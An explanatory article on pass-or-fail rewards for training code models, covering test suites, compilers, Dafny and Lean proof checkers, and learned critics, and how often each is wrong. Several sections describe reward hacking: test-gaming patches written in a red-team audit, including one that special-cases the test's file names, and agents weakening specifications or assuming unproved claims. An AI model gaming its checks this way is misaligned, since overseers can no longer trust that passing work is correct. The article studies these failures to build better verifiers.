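# Pass-or-fail feedback on generated code from rule-based checkers and critic models

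## What a pass-or-fail verdict on a program is

Large language models learn to write programs in two broad stages. In the first, they learn to imitate existing code. In the second, they write programs, some procedure judges whether each program works, and training makes the approved programs more likely. The judgement is often a single bit, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It may come from running the program on tests or from a second language model that reads the program. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its results depend on how often the judgement is right.

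A small exercise shows how a judgement can go wrong. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from 2021, includes one that asks for a function taking two lists and returning their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. Here are two candidate answers, cut down to their last line:

```python
return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))              # correct
return list(set(sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))))   # wrong
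```

The second is a shortened version of a program that ChatGPT wrote and that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* It sorts the common elements but then turns them back into a set, which in Python does not keep its elements in sorted order. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, the correct program returns 1, 6, 8 and the wrong one returns 8, 1, 6. The wrong program still passes every test in HumanEval. In the test inputs that Liu and colleagues print, all the common elements are below 8, and Python's standard interpreter happens to list a set of such small numbers in ascending order.

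To tell the two programs apart, a judge needs either an input on which they differ and the right answer for that input, or enough knowledge of Python to spot the stray conversion. Comparing the text with a model solution doesn't help, because the wrong line looks very similar to the correct one, and a correct program written with loops would look like neither. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, made this argument against the text-matching scores then in use. It proposed instead to count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which run the code and check that it does what the task requires.

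### The parts of the training loop, and two kinds of critic

The *policy* is the code-writing model being trained. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy. In the exercise above, a rollout is a single function. For an agent working on a whole repository, it is the entire session of reading, editing and running commands that ends in a patch. A *verifier* is anything that judges a rollout, and its pass-or-fail output is the *verdict*. Some verifiers are *rule-based checkers*, which follow a fixed procedure such as running tests, compiling the code or checking a proof. Others are *critics*, which are trained or prompted models that read a program and predict whether it is correct, usually without running it.

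"Critic" already had a different meaning in reinforcement learning, and papers on code use the word in both senses. In the actor-critic methods described in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024), an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. When the actor is a language model, this critic looks at a half-written answer and predicts the reward still to come. Training uses the prediction as a baseline and credits an attempt for doing better than predicted. The critic is usually about as large as the actor, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a model reasoning at length may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

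GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each rollout with others on the same task instead of using a value estimator. Researchers therefore call it "critic-free", a label that would still apply if a second language model supplied every verdict. From here on, "critic" means only a model that judges finished work. Other researchers call such a model a learned evaluator, a model-based verifier, an execution-free verifier or a reward model.

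Reinforcement learning in this setting makes rewarded outputs more likely. The policy writes several rollouts for one task (16 for DeepSeek-R1), and the verifier marks each 1 or 0. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters so that rollouts like the ones that passed become more probable and rollouts like the ones that failed become less so, and the cycle repeats with the changed policy. Nobody has to supply a model solution. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to natural selection, in which types that do better than average spread through a population. Training favours whatever the verifier passes, including wrong programs, and it cannot favour correct programs if the policy never produces one.

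### Counting the mistakes

A *false positive* is a wrong program that the verifier passes, such as the faulty list function that passes HumanEval's tests. A *false negative* is a correct program that the verifier fails, perhaps because a test requires a detail that the task description never mentioned. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct programs that fail. Instead of the false-negative rate, many papers report *recall*, the share of correct programs that pass, which equals one minus the false-negative rate. *Precision* is the share of passed programs that are correct.

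Rad and colleagues combine the two error rates in a single number, Youden's index, which statisticians have used since 1950:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0, a wrong program is as likely to pass as a correct one, so the verdict carries no information about correctness. Below 0, wrong programs are more likely to pass than correct ones. When the verifier's mistakes are random, the sign of J largely determines whether training improves the policy.

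Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are correct, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%. It passes 190 of the 200 correct programs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 30% of the programs that training reinforces are wrong. If the policy improves until 600 of its 1,000 programs are correct, the same verifier passes 570 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, and 93% of its passes are correct. On very hard tasks, where only 20 programs in 1,000 are correct, most of the programs it passes are wrong.

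| Correct programs in 1,000 | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% | 0.85 |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 600 | 570 | 40 | 93% | 0.85 |

The verifier is the same in each row. Precision depends on the mix of programs as well as on the verifier, so precision measured on one policy's output does not carry over to another policy, or to the same policy later in training. As the share of correct programs rises, precision rises but fail verdicts become less reliable. With 200 correct programs, 10 of the 730 that fail should have passed, about 1%; with 600 correct, it is 30 of 390, or nearly 8%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. A verifier that fails everything is 80% accurate on the batch with 200 correct programs, even though its J is 0.

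The table simplifies by holding the two error rates fixed. A stronger policy makes different mistakes from a weaker one, and they may be harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier working without reference answers whose false-positive rate was 32% on responses from a weak generator and 83% on those from a strong one. Its false-negative rate was 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. J can therefore also fall during training, whereas precision changes with the policy's success rate even when the verifier's error rates stay the same.

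It is also hard to know which programs are really correct. Researchers compare a verifier with a stricter one, usually a larger set of tests, but the stricter one makes mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which an extended test suite rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Published error rates for verifiers are therefore estimates against an imperfect standard, and a difference of a percentage point or two between them may mean very little.

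### From critics to rules, and partly back

Learned critics were in use by 2022, when the CodeRL system trained one alongside unit tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) includes CodeRL in its survey of more than 50 papers on rewards for programming tasks.

The turn to rules came with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and they checked answers to competition programming problems by running them against a prepared suite of tests. Guo and colleagues give two reasons for keeping neural reward models out of this part of the training. They had observed that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. Both reasons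 are plausible, but the evidence for the first is narrow, because the exploitation they document involved a model scoring general preferences rather than a critic predicting whether a program works. They used that preference model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

Rule-based checking can also be slow. Guo and colleagues reported that evaluating software-engineering tasks took so long that they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and DeepSeek-R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor on those tasks. A contest program usually runs in seconds, but checking a patch to a real repository requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, and then a run of the project's tests. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the evaluation takes a lot of resources, flaky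 tests pass or fail unpredictably, and the signal arrives only at the end of a long series of actions. Together AI, which helped to train the coding agent DeepSWE in 2025, ran 512 isolated test environments in parallel at every iteration and cut the time limit for the tests to 5 minutes, compared with 30 in the official benchmark.

A critic that only reads the patch needs none of this infrastructure, which explains much of the renewed interest in critics during 2025 and 2026. Most of the new systems still used tests, however. Masud and colleagues describe R2E-Gym, which pairs test runs with a verifier that does not execute the code, and DeepSWE, which learned from test results and then used a learned verifier to choose among finished patches. For repository work, they recommend rewarding test results wherever tests exist and treating other signals as auxiliary.

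### Why one bit

A suite of 50 tests produces 50 results, and a critic can usually give a probability. Designers who reduce either to a 1 or a 0 deliberately discard information. They do this partly for convenience and partly because correctness is all or nothing for many uses, so a patch that fixes a bug but breaks something else is unacceptable. Together AI gave DeepSWE a 1 if the patch passed every test in a selected sample within the time limit and a 0 otherwise, a choice it made "to keep things simple".

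Partial credit also encourages tricks. If passing half the tests earns half the reward, a program can earn that half by printing memorised answers or handling only the easy inputs. The developers of DeepCoder, an open model from April 2025, rewarded a program only if it passed all the sampled tests. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* lists preventing such tricks as one benefit. The rule makes them less rewarding, but a program can still pass by gaming every sampled test. A program can also be wrong and pass without tricks, as the faulty list function did with a full suite.

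The best evidence for pass-or-fail reward comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding either a full pass or the share of tests passed (partial credit), and held the other settings constant. They trained one of the models with two methods, which gave four comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, a single attempt solved 46.4% of the held-out problems after training on pass-or-fail reward and 44.2% after training on partial credit. In the other three comparisons, the two rewards finished within 0.3 percentage points of each other. When each problem got 16 attempts, pass-or-fail reward was ahead in all four comparisons, by roughly 2 points. Partial credit sped up early training in the main experiment, but the lead faded. The gaps are small and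 the models fairly small, so the cautious reading is that partial credit brought no lasting gain, not that it does harm.

Li and colleagues trace the result to what a pass rate measures. In one of their examples, the task is to fill each cell of a grid with the product of all the other entries. One program multiplied all the entries into one enormous number and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, although its approach was a dead end. Another program was closer to a real solution but scored lower because of a logical slip. Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 sort failed programs into near-misses and dead ends. The policy had produced both kinds on 318 problems, and on 116 of those the top-scoring dead end passed more tests than the top-scoring near-miss. DeepSeek-R1 may have sorted some programs wrongly, but the counts are high enough to cast doubt on the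 idea that passing more tests means being closer to correct.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the policy learns nothing from a task when every rollout fails, because all the rewards are equal. This happens most often on the hardest problems. A 0 also does not show where the error is or how close the program came to passing. If the test suite is good enough to catch the faulty list function, that function scores the same as an empty file. Under Together AI's rule, a patch that times out also gets the same score as one that gives wrong answers.

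A program that scores 1 can still have serious faults. Masud and colleagues note that a program can meet its functional requirements and still be insecure, slow or hard to read, and ordinary tests rarely measure these qualities. Some designers add separate scores for them, but must then decide how much each should weigh against correctness. Posterior-GRPO, a system that Masud and colleagues survey, avoids part of that problem by rewarding good reasoning only after the program has passed its tests.

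## How tests, compilers and proof checkers decide, and where they are wrong

Most rule-based checkers run tests. For a short exercise or a contest problem, the procedure has five steps:

1. The checker extracts the code from the policy's answer, which usually contains some explanation too. If there is no code, the attempt fails.
2. It attaches the code to a test harness. When the task asks for a function, the harness calls that function with prepared arguments. When the task asks for a whole program, as contests do, the harness feeds it text and collects what it prints.
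3. It runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage, and stops any run that exceeds a limit on time or memory.
4. It compares each output with the expected one, perhaps ignoring spaces or small rounding differences.
5. It returns 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

The expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, a program that the task's author takes to be correct. A mistake in that program becomes a mistake in the tests. Some problems have several right answers, such as two equally short routes through a maze. If the tests list only one, correct programs that return another will fail, so the author has to supply a routine that accepts any valid answer.

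Checking a patch to an existing project takes more machinery. The usual template comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), SWE-bench was built by searching project histories for changes that resolved a reported issue and keeping the tests that failed before the change and passed after it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a later benchmark of the same kind, whose tasks include an instruction, a container holding the project as it stood before the fix, a reference patch, a hidden patch that adds tests, and two lists of tests to grade. Tests on the fail-to-pass list failed before the fix and must now pass, which shows that the patch solves the issue. Tests on the pass-to-pass list already passed and must still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything they cover. The checker adds the hidden tests to the patched project, runs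 both lists, reads the results from the output, and gives a verdict of 0 if any test on either list fails.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, which would make both error rates zero. This standard is hard for repository tests to meet because developers wrote them to accompany one particular fix. The tests may leave much of the issue unchecked, and may also depend on details of that fix that nobody else could guess.

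### Wrong programs that pass

The faulty list function from HumanEval passed because no test exposed it. Liu and colleagues caught it with EvalPlus, a system they released in 2023 to enlarge test suites. ChatGPT first reads the reference solution and writes about 30 inputs for each task. A second program then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the candidate on every input and fails the candidate if their outputs differ. It raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.

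Liu and colleagues scored 26 language models on the old and the new tests. GPT-4's first-attempt pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The largest relative fall for any model was 19.3% with one sampled attempt per task, and 28.9% with 100 attempts, of which only one had to pass. More attempts give a wrong program more chances to pass. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones. All these models are now old, but the enlarged test set, HumanEval+, is still in use, for instance in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). Small test suites also persist in training data. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues count about 4,000 problems with five or fewer tests in TACO, a large collection of contest problems.

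Repository tests also let wrong patches through. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. The patches were for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had screened. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and wrote up to three patches per task. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. One of these patches set some security variables only for the exact file names in the test.

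An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi's survey cites as 28.5%. Comparison with the reference lowered the figure because the supposed exploit turned out to be the correct fix on three of the original 14 tasks. Using a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised it again.

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
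|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because a valid fix can differ from the reference patch on inputs not described in the issue. The bottom row is closest to the conditions of a policy in training, which has no access to the reference patch. The sample includes tasks from only 2 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified.

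These percentages count the tasks on which a determined attacker finds at least one hole, so they are not false-positive rates. *RoboBugBench* cites a similar count from other researchers, who found, for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one incorrect patch that passed.

Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of the open coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, to see how often ordinary attempts pass by mistake. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, 19.4% also behaved differently on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those differences and judged most harmless, which left 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. With a second model's review, the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. The same method gave 5.4% on patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% on a collection from NVIDIA. The first reviews therefore imply that the tests'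 precision is roughly 93% to 98%, though no person labelled any of the cases. Many of the wrong fixes are incomplete, such as a registry that loads 400 of its 589 entries. In two of the NVIDIA tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same upstream change, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue.

Other estimates are far higher. Rajan cites TestJack, a system that writes new tests for each passing patch and keeps those that the reference passes. TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts on a benchmark called DeepSWE (not the agent of the same name). Rajan's own check of 1,344 passing patches on that benchmark confirmed only 12 as wrong, less than 1%. The two studies looked at different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from their rules for calling a patch wrong. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if there was a difference on a stated requirement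 and three model reviews agreed, so 12 is a lower bound. TestJack's figure could be too high if some of its new tests check for details of the reference that a valid patch need not share.

### Correct programs that fail

A hidden test can fail a patch that does what the issue asks. For example, if an issue asks for an error when a file is missing and the test also checks the exact wording of the error message, a patch with different wording fails. Tests like this were one reason for creating SWE-bench Verified. According to *RoboBugBench*, 93 annotators examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, and the creators then kept 500 tasks.

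Some unfair tests survived the screening. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later audit by OpenAI of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models had solved them inconsistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. Rajan reports that the tests for at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks reject correct solutions. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that share doesn't represent the whole benchmark, but even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective.

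*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents, for unfair tests. Reviewers can disagree about whether a test is unfair, so the audit uses concrete examples as evidence. Two models review each assertion, an individual check within a test, and flag any that might reject a correct patch. A coding agent then writes a witness, a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference patch in the flagged detail. If the tests reject the witness, this is evidence that the flagged assertion is unfair. The method depends on the witness being correct, and it misses any unfair assertion that neither model flags.

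The usual repair in that audit adds the missing requirement to the task description and leaves the tests unchanged. This is hard to do without giving away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed both a check for leaked hints and a second round of the audit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* took a similar approach and accepted a repair only if a fresh solution, written from the edited instruction alone, passed the hidden tests. It repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks and released 642. Rajan reports that this took 404 engineer-hours, and then found wrong patches that pass the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the release.

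The expected answer in a test can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, about 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether dates are valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing parentheses. None of the original tests used a date that exposed the mistake, so it didn't affect their results. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions before generating new tests. Otherwise, some of the new tests would have failed every correct program.

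Flaky tests also cause false negatives. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) traces them to dependence on time, test order or random seeds, to network services that change, and to unpredictable timing in the file system or between threads. To filter them out, it runs the reference patch three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and keeps a task only if the results are identical. This removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks, most of which had tests that relied on time zones, randomised hashing or the order of items in a set.

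Three runs reliably catch only the flakiest tests. A test that fails one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three. Flaky tests may also become more common as coding agents write more of the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) applied static analysis to tests in open-source projects and flagged agent-written tests as potentially flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones. The analysis detects risky patterns, such as random values and file access, so many of the flagged tests may be stable in practice.

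### More tests trade one error for the other

When a program has to pass every test, an extra test can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. Adding tests therefore never raises the false-positive rate and never lowers the false-negative rate. J improves if the new tests reject a larger share of the wrong programs than of the correct ones. If each of 50 new tests mistakenly failed 1% of correct programs, independently of the others, only about 60% of correct programs would pass all 50.

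The hardest part of generating a test is getting the expected output right. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) examines tests from AceCoder, a system in which a language model writes inputs and outputs together. For one contest problem, AceCoder produced 16 tests whose main size parameters never exceeded 5, while another generator produced inputs of sizes up to 100,000. A model that must predict the output without running code does better on small inputs, and AceCoder's filter tends to discard larger tests because they more often contain errors. Programs that were far too slow for the contest passed the remaining tests.

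Themis avoids this by having the model write programs instead of tests. One program encodes the limits in the problem statement, such as a list of at most 50 items, and rejects inputs that break them. Another generates typical inputs, edge cases and hard cases. The reference solution is then run on these inputs to produce the expected outputs. The generated tests need filtering, and only about half to three quarters survived it, depending on the model. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the programs, the finished suites caught 95.6% of a collection of wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for the original tests and 66.2% for tests made by the EvalPlus method. Ye and colleagues had language models write those wrong solutions by imitating programmers of varying skill, so the mistakes may differ from those of a policy in training. They don't report how many correct programs the new tests reject.

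A small test suite can be strict. Ye and colleagues cut their suites to about 20 tests per problem and still caught 94.7% of the wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues reduced 764 tests per task to 16, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small suite compared with 76.2% on the full one. The most effective rule for choosing tests was to keep those that had already caught wrong programs from other models.

The result of a new test can be ambiguous even when there are many known solutions to compare. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used contest problems that had both correct and incorrect human submissions. They kept a generated test only if human solutions agreed on the output. When a submission labeled correct failed a new test, the test might be invalid, the label might be wrong, or the problem might be unsuitable for automatic checking. Filtering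 for cleaner labels left 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

Repository tasks often have only one reference patch, and writing a working test for them is harder. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the exploits in the audit, and ran each one on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that either passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding any of those to the suite would make it reject the reference solution. Six defective tests that were examined more closely had mistakes such as a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour.

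In another run, Rajan skipped this check and had a language model judge whether the new tests blocked the exploits. The model rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The approach worked much better when Rajan ran every new test on both a correct and a wrong patch. For 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, this produced 290 tests that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails.

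A test that accepts the reference patch can still reject other correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* discusses SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-ABS team found that some new tests in 53 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The final suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about 20%. The review points out that a count of defective tasks does not give the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Measuring that share requires several correct patches per task, written in different ways, and few benchmarks have them. A stricter suite may also do little to improve the policy. In one experiment on the leaky tests of MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, Rajan notes a held-out difference of only 0.20 percentage points.

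### Programs that are correct but slow

A contest problem comes with a time limit, so a program that gives the right answers too slowly is wrong. If all the test inputs are small, it still passes, a false positive that Ye and colleagues call a "slow positive". An ordinary programming task may state no limit, but the sandbox needs one, so a slow program that meets every stated requirement can fail, which is a false negative. Shortening the limit to speed up training, as Together AI did for DeepSWE, makes such false negatives more likely.

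Ordinary tests reveal little about a program's speed. In the contest data that Chambon and colleagues used for training, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% finished in under half a second. When runs are this short, a delay of a few hundredths of a second can hide the difference between two programs. They added tests with large inputs, and the slowest 1% of these took more than 3.7 seconds.

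Even with longer tests, running times vary with the other work on the machine if the sandbox shares processors with the model generating rollouts. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs under these conditions, a program's speed rank against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. Isolating each run on separate servers removed most of this variation. A pass-or-fail verdict depends less on exact timing than a ranking does, but a program close to the time limit can still pass on one run and fail on the next.

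### Compilers, type checkers and static analysers

Some checkers check a program without running it, so they need neither test inputs nor expected outputs. A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can execute, and rejects code that breaks the language's grammar or uses undefined names. A type checker, often part of the compiler, rejects operations on the wrong kind of data, such as calling a method that an object does not have. Static analysers look for deeper faults, including variables used before they have a value and loops that never end. No analyser can determine whether every program's loops will end, so each one must miss some endless loops or reject some sound code.

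A type checker's conclusion can apply to every possible input, unlike a test suite's, but it covers only a narrow set of properties. Both versions of the list function take two lists and return a list, so a type checker would normally accept the wrong one.

Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, used a compiler as a source of reward because most existing code comes without tests. Their method, RLCF, first compiles the policy's Java program. If compilation fails, the training procedure cuts the program off at the first error and gives only the code up to that point a reward of −1. If the program compiles, a second model compares it with an example solution, and the policy receives a positive reward if that model cannot identify which program the policy generated.

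They also trained the policy on each signal alone. One prompt was for a program that prints "bust" if three integers add up to at least 22, and "win" otherwise. The policy trained only on compiler feedback wrote code that passed all the static checks but made no sense. Training only on the second model's judgement produced code that resembled the example but contained trivial errors.

The results of the combined method show that successful compilation is weak evidence of correctness. For CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, training raised the share of first attempts that compile from 60.7% to 71.8%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 4.5% to 5.1%. If the tests are taken as the truth, the compiler alone would have accepted about 59% of the wrong programs before training and 70% afterwards. It would have had no false negatives, since a program must compile to pass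 its tests. Its J therefore fell from 0.41 to 0.30, and the other two models that Jain and colleagues trained follow the same pattern. Once nearly all of a policy's programs compile, the compiler can hardly separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. Compilation is therefore more useful as a first filter than as the only check. Some systems that Masud and colleagues survey use it this way. For example, the code translator CoTran checks syntax by compiling and behaviour by running tests.

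### How a proof becomes a verdict

A proof checker can cover every input, as a type checker does, and can also address what the program is supposed to compute. It needs a formal specification, which states the requirements in a logical language. For the list exercise, a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, could look like this:

```dafny
method Common(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
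  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] < r[j]
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> (x in a && x in b)
```

The first "ensures" line requires each item of the result to be smaller than the ones after it, so the result is sorted and has no duplicates. The second requires a number to be in the result exactly when it is in both inputs. The verifier derives logical claims, called proof obligations, from these lines and the body of the program. An automatic solver then tries to prove each claim. If it proves them all, the program meets the specification for every pair of lists.

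The programmer usually has to give the solver hints. For a loop that searches a list for a number, the programmer might add that the number is not among the items examined so far. Such a statement is a loop invariant, and the verifier checks that it holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. In Lean, a language widely used for mathematics, a person or an automated prover supplies a proof, and a program called the kernel checks it.

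A fail verdict from a proof checker may mean only that the proof is incomplete. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by removing all the hints from correct programs and asking a language model with 35 billion parameters to restore them. Before training, the model completed 67.4% of the proofs on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and 3.1% on SWE-Proof, which models changes to real Python projects. Since all the programs were correct, each failure was a false negative as a judgment of the code.

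Ma and colleagues (October 2026) then trained agents with the verifier as the source of reward. In each attempt, the agent has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read which obligations failed, revise and submit. A submission's score starts with the weighted share of obligations it satisfies, a number between 0 and 1. A complete proof adds 2. Altering the specification subtracts 1 and removes the bonus for a complete proof, and telling the verifier to assume something instead of proving it subtracts 3. A complete and honest proof therefore scores at least 2, an honest partial one between 0 and 1, and a dishonest one no more than 0. The environment fixes the number of obligations before the agent starts, so the agent can't raise its score by adding trivial claims and proving them.

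When the 35-billion-parameter model had to write both code and proof, training with a graded reward raised its success on held-out DafnyBench tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%, and on SWE-Proof from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same held-out tasks. They also trained an otherwise identical version with a pass-or-fail reward. On DafnyBench, it reached only 71.0% for code and proof together, compared with 93.5% for the graded reward. The gap was much smaller when only the hints were missing, with 75.2% for the pass-or-fail reward and 76.7% for the graded one.

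Li and colleagues found no lasting gain from partial credit for tests, so this large difference needs an explanation. One factor is that tasks requiring both code and proof are difficult, so it is common for every attempt in a group to fail, and the policy can learn from such a group only if the reward is graded. Partial credit may also mean more here, because each proved obligation establishes a fact about the program, while a program can pass most tests with an approach that cannot lead to a correct solution.

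### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Changing "<==>" to "==>" in the last line of the specification above removes only one character, but the line then no longer requires the result to contain all the common numbers. It only requires every number in the result to be in both inputs. A program that always returns an empty list now satisfies the specification, and the verifier will correctly certify it, even though the specification no longer describes the task.

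Ma and colleagues compare each submission's specification with the original, which stops the policy from weakening it. The comparison does not detect errors in the original, and longer specifications leave more room for them. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

SWE-Proof has a further gap because the agent verifies a separate model of the required behaviour, not the project's own code. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues asked for both a verified model and a patch to the project. The agent's best rates were 88.1% for complete proofs and 72.5% for patches that passed the project's hidden tests. So when the proof rate was highest, at least 15% of attempts produced a complete proof but a failing patch. Some of those tests may be unfair, but a proof about the model cannot show whether the patch works.

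The most detailed evidence on faulty specifications comes from mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five sets of problems that pair a question in ordinary language with a formal statement in Lean, which serves as the specification. Automatic checks on 13 versions of these sets, with about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about risky patterns, such as a division with no guard against zero. For 398 findings, the checks also produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault. Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the 398 faults, and nearly all of those 208 involve axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

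Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without warning. Other faults come from translation. One problem in an earlier version of CombiBench required a sequence to have no period shorter than N, but the Lean statement counted 0 as a period of every sequence. The assumptions then contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof passed. A problem in ProverBench cannot be proved as stated because its source had swapped two variables in an equation.

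Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how faulty problem statements can lower or raise test scores. They corrected by hand 20 statements with certified faults. Two automated provers had solved none of these problems before the corrections, and solved 3 and 2 of them afterward. On ProofNet, another of the five sets, correcting statements that were weaker than the original problems lowered the pass rates. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and its overall score may look reasonable because their effects partly cancel.

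The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof command report success without the usual kernel check, and at least three published solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but errors in translating English into logic are harder to fix, because no formal procedure can confirm that a logical statement means what the English sentence was supposed to mean.

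A surprisingly easy proof sometimes reveals that a problem was mistranslated into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared. Language models can also look for such errors directly. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches between the English and Lean statements, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real, so a person still has to check each flagged statement.

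## How critic models learn to judge programs

A critic can judge a program that nobody has set up to run. It learns from programs labeled with verdicts, which for most critics come from tests. Researchers collect programs written by language models, run each one against its tests once, and store the result. They then train the critic to predict that result from the program's text.

The critic also learns the tests' mistakes. The faulty list function passes every HumanEval test, so a training set built from HumanEval would label it 1, and training would penalise a critic for rejecting the function because of the stray conversion. Scattered mistakes may do limited harm because the critic fits a pattern across thousands of programs, but it learns consistent mistakes, such as passing every slow program, as part of that pattern. Researchers usually evaluate the critic against tests as well, so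 most published accuracy figures measure agreement with tests.

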